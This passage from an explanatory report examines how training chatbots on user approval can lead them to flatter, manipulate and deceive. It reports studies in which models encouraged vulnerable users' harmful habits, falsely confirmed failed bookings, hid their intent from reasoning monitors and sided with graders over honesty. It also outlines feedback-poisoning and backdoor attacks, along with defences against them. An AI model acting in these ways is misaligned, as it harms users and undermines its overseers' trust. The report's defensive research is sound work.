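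| Updates so far | Prefer flattery | Prefer candour | Share preferring flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 450 | 52.6% |
| 2 | 500 | 405 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 500 | 365 | 57.8% |
| 4 | 500 | 328 | 60.4% |
| 5 | 500 | 295 | 62.9% |

The approval rate has risen by 13 percentage points because 205 dissatisfied users have left, not because anyone has changed their mind. The number of satisfied users is still 500. If this continues, only the people who like flattery will be left, and the flattering model will be performatively stable. If the first update had been candid and had driven away the other half at the same rate, the candid model would have become stable instead. The first update determines the result because a developer who follows the majority switches abruptly from one policy to the other at 50%.

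Weighting the ratings by topic can't make up for the missing opinions of people who have left. The shop could track the number of satisfied customers as well as the percentage, and ask some former customers why they left. It could also keep a small random group on an older version and compare the share of people who leave each version.

### How much flattery people reward

The example assumes that half of all users reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices between answers. HH-RLHF comes from paid workers acting as users, Chatbot Arena from real users voting on a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table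 shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena is the most similar to live feedback, and its voters favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a product that gives personal advice could easily reflect the same preference.

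Users may not notice when flattery harms them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot that always echoed users' beliefs with one that corrected them, and found that the sycophantic one misled novices trying to solve problems.

However, most sycophancy may not start with training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Models trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later rise came from a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check, after which OLMo 3 sided with users' stated opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8% after preference training.

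These results are good evidence that preference data does not cause all sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about training on live approval, because the developers used fixed datasets and the models never influenced who supplied the next batch of data. If a model already flatters users, training on their approval has more flattery to reinforce. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, made the model so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update.

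### Training on simulated thumbs

Training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The model replies to simulated users, whose situations another model has written.
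2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The model trains on these labels with KTO, a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad.

They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
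|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political-questions | Hints at a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

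The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, described in their background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

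Such targeting maximises approval. Of 1,000 conversations, 20 would be with gameable users. Encouraging everyone's habits would please those 20 users but displease most of the other 980, while encouraging only the 20 would please nearly everyone. The selection step may also have increased the small group's influence. A sixteenth of 1,000 conversations is about 62 positive examples, so if all 20 gameable users gave top ratings, they would supply almost a third of them.

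The model could identify gameable users without a note that they were gullible. When the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, it learned to use the colour. When the opening situations were identical, it learned to tell the groups apart over a longer conversation, though less accurately. In that case, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

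The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning privately before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. A monitor that searched the reasoning for hostile intent could therefore miss the problem.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. This had little effect on therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

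They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. Users may never realize that the model manipulated them in this way, though they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

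The filter failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, it missed subtle steering, even though its instructions for bookings explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and a current one would probably catch more, but it would still have to judge the purpose of messages that look harmless, such as a polite question about the weather.

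Standard tests revealed little of the manipulation. Training often left scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test almost unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not make the model safer in therapy-talk. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger manipulation, so developers need to test on conversations like those used in training.

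One way to do so is to send the model the same request twice, once with notes describing an independent user and once with notes describing a dependent one, and compare the answers. This might also reveal milder effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Leaving profiles out of training on user approval would remove one source of cues, but the experiment with identical openings suggests a model could find others.

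The main weakness of the 2024 experiment is that its users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always had a good experience at first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that manipulation can emerge, not that it is common. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real annotators. Meta's training on real users' heart reactions produced only milder faults, such as needless goodbyes. The evidence that models trained on approval learn to single out vulnerable people still comes from simulations.

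### Learning what the grader wants

A model might learn to work out who is scoring it and what that scorer likes, which is more general than learning a set of pleasing habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

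They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, while the other's described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies' behaviour followed their beliefs about what the grader rewarded, the two would act differently.

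| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was also the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model. Across 14 coding tests about style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader when the grader disagreed with users or OpenAI's leaders. There was little or no such trend in disputes that didn't involve the grader.

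The grader in this experiment was mainly a program that checked code, and the researchers warn that a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would have the same effect. If they did, the model would adapt its answers to whatever it predicted users would approve of, and whether it was honest would depend on whether users rewarded honesty. Developers could test this with the same method, using documents that describe users liking one kind of answer and the developer wanting another.

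### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated users, who change their minds as their instructions dictate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

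Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The difference arose partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that a passing remark persuades much less than a long discussion.

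These results are a reason for caution about laboratory studies of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the conversations were set up for persuasion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that this persuasive power has not yet appeared in the real world. Williams and colleagues' results may also not carry over to real use, because their simulated users always brought up the harmful subject themselves.

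But Velez and colleagues tested instructions, not training for approval. The difference matters because their chatbot argued against users' opinions, which people tend to dislike. Users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. On a reward model that predicts what users prefer, subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Training for approval would therefore probably discourage a chatbot from lecturing people about politics and push it towards agreeing with them, which meets much less resistance.

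A chatbot also has more opportunities to flatter users than to influence their views on universal basic income, which seldom comes up. It can flatter in almost any conversation, and someone who wants approval for a gambling habit will raise the subject unprompted. In a side experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 when measured three weeks later.

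An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, less than a third of the margin of error in the eight-week experiment. The experiment is good evidence that a covert instruction about one political topic has little effect on most people, but it can't rule out the targeted behaviour seen in the simulations. Testing for that would require measuring the effects on vulnerable users separately.

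### Asking for ratings later

Many of these problems arise because people rate an answer before they know its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. One version of the chatbot was trained on ratings customers gave at the end of the chat, and another on ratings they gave after they had chosen and learned whether the product met their needs. A larger model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

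Training a chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their choices. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a version trained on delayed ratings correctly said that none of the televisions did.

The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. They scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cheaper ones.

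| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat, although one led most of its customers to buy things they regretted. More end-of-chat ratings would not have revealed the difference.

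The simulated outcomes need to depend on the product and the customer's choice, not on how attractively the chatbot described the product, so that the chatbot gains nothing by creating false hopes. They don't have to be perfectly accurate. Simulation works well when the outcome is clear, as with a screen's resolution, but it is much harder to simulate what a year of encouragement does to someone with a gambling habit.

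Delaying ratings for a short time can make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, users gave their ratings after they had tried the harmful activity and enjoyed it, so the model learned to encourage it. A delay helps only if users give their ratings after the harm appears, which for smoking could take decades.

With real customers, waiting also slows down training. The shop could ask customers to rate an answer after the thirty-day return period, when they know whether they got their refund. But a system that updates every five hours would have released 144 newer versions by then, and customers who had left in frustration might not reply. A more practical approach would be to use the delayed ratings to correct the reward model and to check whether immediate ratings still predict them. The shop can also record outcomes that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as whether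 the refund went through or the customer had to ask again.

Continued use is a weaker measure of long-term benefit. In the eight-week experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot sent about as many messages as those with the ordinary one and trusted it about as much. But when the researchers asked, they said they were less inclined to keep using it, which a developer who tracked only activity would have missed.

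## How users can corrupt a model through its feedback channel

Users can manipulate a model trained on their approval by giving dishonest feedback to change what it tells other users. This is called feedback poisoning. The attacker needs only the chat box and voting buttons that every customer has, not access to the company's computers.

### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was meant to learn more as more people chatted with it, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). It was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as quoted in the BBC's *Tay*, and shut the chatbot down after 16 hours. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats the case as an example of data poisoning.

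Meta took a slower approach in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot whose users could mark each message with a thumbs up or down. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that it too made antisemitic remarks within days. But users' votes hadn't caused the remarks, because Meta was still collecting the votes and hadn't yet trained the model on them. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes updating the model in batches and using methods that filter out suspicious feedback or give it less weight.

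*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as hostile, meaning that they sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. But hostile users didn't always vote dishonestly. In ordinary conversations, paid reviewers approved of 91.7% of the messages that users had liked and 84.8% of those with no vote. In hostile conversations the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%, so a like was still some evidence of a good message. Discarding every vote from hostile users would therefore lose honest feedback.

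### Planting a falsehood with votes

Many users attacked Tay, and the attack was easy to notice. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what one ordinary user could do quietly. The attacker chooses the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. The developer later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's.

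The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with checks on Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public feedback dataset. Training used KTO, which learns from single votes.

The researchers first measured an upper limit on the attack's effect by letting the attacker write training examples directly. After training, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the change.

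An attacker limited to prompts and votes did less well, especially on open questions.

| What the attacker planted | Chosen in two-option questions | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Code that skips a standard security check | 53% | 60% |

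The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack. General test scores again stayed about the same. A model that picked at random between two options would choose the false one half the time, so 51% may mean only that the model no longer favored the true option. When the researchers asked about the animal without offering options, the model went back to its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

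The code result is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency a model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. This kind of insecure code is common, and it runs, so the programmer may not notice anything wrong.

The attack also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These figures are much smaller than those for KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable. They did not test a commercial pipeline, which might filter votes, limit accounts or combine votes with other rewards. They found that GPT-5 produced the planted answers in 43% of attempts, so the first half of the attack works on a much stronger model, but they did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

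Earlier attacks assumed more control. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned public sets of comparisons with their own answers, which praised or criticised a company or group such as Coca-Cola or refugees. With 1–5% of the data poisoned, the reward model scored the planted answers above the originally preferred ones 80–95% of the time. Training against that reward model then made such answers more common with each round. An attacker can also flip labels without changing the answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises one such attack, RankPoison, in which flipped labels made a model write longer answers without much effect on its other behaviour.

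### Why honest votes don't always dilute false ones

A small share of false votes can dominate the feedback on one topic, even when most users are honest. Suppose the shop collects 100,000 votes, of which 500, or 0.5%, are false. If all 500 concern the warranty on one brand of headphones, and honest customers have cast just 100 votes on that subject, the attacker has cast 83% of the 600 votes about the warranty. The other 99,400 votes are about refunds, delivery and opening hours, and contain little information about the warranty.

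The formulas for reward models show how much damage this could do. If each of the 600 votes compares the true answer with a false promise of a lifetime warranty, a reward model that fits the votes exactly will score the false promise ln(500/100) ≈ 1.61 points higher. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the false promise by e^(1.61/0.25), or about 625. If the reference model made this promise in 1% of its answers, the trained policy would make it in 86%. A real reward model wouldn't fit the votes so exactly, because it generalises from what it has learned about other warranties.

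Honest votes also accumulate slowly. If 1% of customers vote, the shop needs 50,000 conversations about that warranty to collect 500 honest votes, which would only match the attacker's.

Hillel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their financial news test, where 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while the clean ones mostly push in unrelated directions and so cancel little of the effect.

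The largest experiments on this question planted hidden triggers instead of using votes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

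A trigger phrase is an extreme case of a rare topic, because almost no honest example contains it. These results therefore support the dilution argument where honest data are scarce, but they don't show that 250 votes could change what a model says about a popular subject. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their triggers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them.

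On public leaderboards, false votes can more easily move a model that has received few real ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' choices. In simulations based on 1.7 million of its votes, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes. Lifting the model in 129th place by four places took only 381, largely because it had received about a twentieth as many votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that voting on other models as well is more efficient and can improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes.

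### Limiting what each account can do

A gate such as ExAUL can tolerate some hostile input because it adjusts only a threshold. Protecting the reward model and the policy is harder, and the simplest first step is to limit how many votes count from each account. If the shop counted at most five votes per account on any topic, one attacker would have 5 of the 105 votes on the headphone warranty, or about 5%. To have all 500 votes counted, the attacker would need 100 accounts.

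A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive without preventing it. The leaderboard researchers estimate the cost of accounts by multiplying the number needed by the price of each, and recommend requiring a login tied to an email address, social media profile or phone number. They concede that a rich attacker could hire people to vote. They also suggest setting the cap near the median user's activity, which would restrict about half of honest users. The shop could also count warranty votes only from customers who have bought the product. That would make each false account much more expensive, but it would ignore people who ask about the warranty before deciding whether to buy.

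### Weighting votes by reliability

The shop could give less weight to accounts whose votes are often wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed this approach at Meta. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages, using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls. To find bad labels, they divided the data into parts, trained on all but one, and compared the classifier's predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then remove the labels that differed from the predictions, all labels from users whose labels differed too often, or both.

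The table gives the final classifier's error rate. "Ordinary trolls" reversed 80% of their labels, while "gaslight trolls" submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
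| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at each user's whole record clearly helped against ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, every filter in the table except the one with perfect knowledge made results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. A false majority on a rare topic creates the same problem, since a filter trained on the shop's warranty votes would learn the attacker's answer and flag the honest customers.

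An attacker can also build a good record before voting dishonestly. In the leaderboard study, a statistical test caught accounts that promoted one model and otherwise voted at random. It missed accounts that followed the public ranking whenever that model wasn't involved. At the shop, the attacker could vote honestly about refunds for a month and lie only about the warranty. The shop should therefore judge each customer's reliability separately for each topic, though most customers vote too rarely for that to work well.

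Attackers can manipulate feedback more easily when honest users disagree. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) modelled the system in which social media users rate explanatory notes on posts. When honest raters in the model were polarised or favoured their own side, a smaller share of coordinated raters could suppress most of the helpful notes.

### Using a median instead of an average

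A single extreme score can move an average a long way. Suppose five groups of customers score an answer 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −20. The average is −3.2, but the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last score were −2,000.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. It shows that a single dishonest rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that averages raters' preferences. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something no one else cares about, as in the rare-topic attack. The proposed remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each rater and take the median of each parameter, with an allowance for uncertainty.

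They also prove that if no rater can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case the policy delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit to k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The median method avoids this loss only under extra assumptions, and even then it removes most, but not all, of the incentive to lie. These results are mathematical and assume simple, linear reward models.

A customer who votes once doesn't supply enough data for a personal reward model. The shop could instead divide accounts at random into nine groups, fit a reward model to each group and use the median score. One account with 500 votes would then corrupt only one of the nine models. A hundred false accounts would be spread across all nine groups, so the median helps most when the shop makes accounts hard to get.

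### Checking votes against trusted comparisons

The shop can use labels from people it trusts to find false votes without relying on a majority. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how the reward model's loss on a small trusted set would change if each training label counted slightly more. A label is suspicious if giving it more weight would raise the loss. They reversed some labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour long or flattering answers, and their method was better at finding the reversed labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection. The trusted set for flattery had only 171 comparisons.

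People checked 100 of the labels that the method flagged in the original data, which had no planted errors, and judged 47 to be wrong. The flagged labels are worth reviewing, but deleting all of them would have removed slightly more good labels than bad. The trusted set must also cover the subject under attack. If it contains nothing about warranties, false votes about warranties may hardly affect the model's loss on it.

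Trusted labels can also improve the reward model directly. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot's reward model on different kinds of feedback. It was 80.7% accurate when trained only on users' thumbs ratings, and filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid workers, about a quarter as many as the thumbs ratings, gave 88.8%, and combining these labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The test answers also came from paid workers, which favours the model trained on their labels. Still, because filtering helped so little, the shop should probably pay for trusted labels before it builds an elaborate filter.

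### Reviewing sudden shifts and limiting what votes can change

A rare topic is easy to attack, but a sudden rise in votes on it is also easy to notice. If the headphone warranty normally gets two votes a week and suddenly gets 200, the shop can leave those votes out of training until an employee has read the conversations. The employee should check where the votes came from as well as the content of the answers, since Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted answers were hard to detect because they closely resembled normal ones. The leaderboard study tested alarms for unusual accounts, so it provides only indirect evidence for alarms by topic. A patient attacker could avoid a topic alarm by adding a few votes each week until they became part of the normal level, and honest complaints after a product recall would set it off.

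The shop can also limit which questions votes may settle. Customers know whether an answer was clear or too long, but the returns period and the warranty are in the shop's own documents. Hillel and colleagues found that training on votes can change more than style, so telling the developers to use votes only for tone isn't enough. The shop would have to leave votes on factual and security questions out of training and send them to employees as possible error reports. It could also avoid using upvoted answers as examples for the policy to imitate. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack was weaker when the reward model and the policy learned from separate data.

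Where votes do count, a cap on their effect would limit the damage. Suppose the shop keeps a second reward model, trained only on trusted labels, that scores the true and false warranty answers equally. If votes could move the gap between the two scores by at most half a point, then with τ = 0.25, training would multiply the odds of the false promise by 7.4 instead of 625, and its share would rise from 1% to 7% instead of 86%. These figures are calculated, and the defence has not been tested. The same cap would also slow down honest corrections.

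### The cost to honest minorities

All of these defences treat unusual votes as suspicious, but some unusual votes are right. Suppose 2% of 10,000 accounts are dishonest, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest accounts. It flags 180 dishonest accounts and 490 honest ones, so 73% of the flagged accounts are honest. Those honest accounts are unlikely to be a random selection. For example, blind customers who use screen readers may consistently downvote answers laid out as tables, and a filter that compares accounts with the majority could flag them for disagreeing so often. A median would also ignore their votes, however much the tables inconvenience them.

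The first users to notice a mistake face the same problem. When the shop cuts its returns period to fourteen days, the first customers to downvote the answer "thirty days" will disagree with the model, with older votes and with most other customers. Using a language model to judge the votes may not help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers revised with and without users' feedback. The feedback helped models fix the problems users had raised, but when a fix depended on that feedback, language model judges often preferred the answer that was still wrong.

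The shop could reduce this harm by giving flagged votes less weight instead of deleting them, and by having employees read a random sample of them each week. The sample should include extra votes from small groups and on rare topics, where a filter has the least evidence and the fewest other customers can support an honest customer's view. When employees find that a flagged customer was right, they can add the corrected comparison to the trusted set, so that the next filter doesn't penalise others for the same complaint.

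## Checking an update before release and undoing it afterwards

Caps, filters and trusted labels make bad feedback less likely to change the model, but some will still get through, so the shop should treat every new checkpoint as possibly faulty. It can test the checkpoint in stages, letting more customers use it at each stage, and keep the old version ready in case the tests miss something.

### From fixed tests to full release

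The first stage involves no customers. The shop runs the old and new versions on the same set of questions and looks for questions that only the new version gets wrong, as Cursor does with its regression tests for Composer. Suppose the set has 1,000 questions, and the new version corrects 25 old mistakes but makes 35 new ones. It gets ten fewer questions right overall, but the margin of error on that difference is 1.96 × √60, or about 15, so the drop may be chance. Staff should still read the 35 new mistakes, because a single promise of a refund that the shop doesn't offer may be enough to hold back the update, whatever the total.

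Small losses can also add up. If the shop accepts any version that scores within one percentage point of its predecessor, ten releases could each pass the check and together lose up to ten points. To prevent this, the shop can compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the last release.

Next, experienced staff talk to the new version freely. They may notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for, such as an ingratiating tone, but they can hold only a limited number of conversations.

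The shop can then run the new version silently beside the old one. Both receive every live request, but customers see only the old version's answers. Staff can compare the two sets of answers and recalibrate the gate's threshold for the new version's confidence scores before any customer depends on it. The shop has to disconnect the new version from tools that take real actions, or one request could trigger two refunds. Customers reply only to the old version's answers, so the shop can't learn how they would react to the new ones or how those conversations would continue.

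Real customers see the update only after those checks. The shop might assign 1% of them at random, keep each person on the same version throughout, and compare them with everyone else. Partners or volunteers wouldn't be a fair sample. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. The model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the head start was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to stage a release, but those organisations' experience is weak evidence of how ordinary users will fare.

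If the results from the small group are good, the shop raises the share in steps, perhaps to 10%, 50% and then everyone, and monitors each step. It should write down beforehand which results would stop the release, because people can easily explain away a bad result after weeks of work on an update.

### How rare faults get through a trial

If a fault occurs independently in a share p of conversations, the chance that a trial of n conversations contains no example of it is

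(1 − p)^n.

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that a trial of 20,000 conversations misses it completely is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%. The table gives this chance for other fault rates and trial sizes.

| Conversations in the trial | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
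| 20,000 | under 0.001% | 14% | 82% |
| 100,000 | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 37% |

A trial needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, where p is the probability that the fault appears in any one conversation. For a fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 conversations, that is about 30,000. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, the trial takes 300 days. At 50%, it takes six. A small test group limits how many customers a fault can hurt, but makes the shop less likely to see the fault.

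These figures hold only if monitoring catches every occurrence of the fault. If it catches half, the chance of missing the fault entirely in 20,000 conversations rises from 14% to 37%.

The number of people in the trial matters too. Suppose the 20,000 conversations come from only 50 heavy users, and the fault affects the 2% of people who depend on the chatbot for approval. There is a 36% chance that the trial includes none of those people, however many conversations each user has. Standard benchmarks also missed this kind of targeting in the 2024 experiments with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so neither a trial like this nor the benchmarks can be relied on to catch it.

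Showing that a fault has become more common takes far more data than finding it once. If the fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations with the old version and 2 of 10,000 with the new one, trials of 20,000 conversations each would turn up, on average, two cases and four, too few to show a difference. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 235,000 conversations with each version.

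An average satisfaction score is even less sensitive. If the fault makes one customer in 10,000 give a rating of 1 instead of 5, the average falls by 0.0004. With 20,000 ratings for each version and a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.02, or 50 times that drop. If the fault is flattery, the affected customers may give higher ratings, which would raise the average. The shop should count serious faults separately and have staff read a random sample of conversations, plus extra ones on risky subjects.

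On a large service, even a rare fault affects many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations would occur 50,000 times a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release check involved a fault that appeared often. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2.

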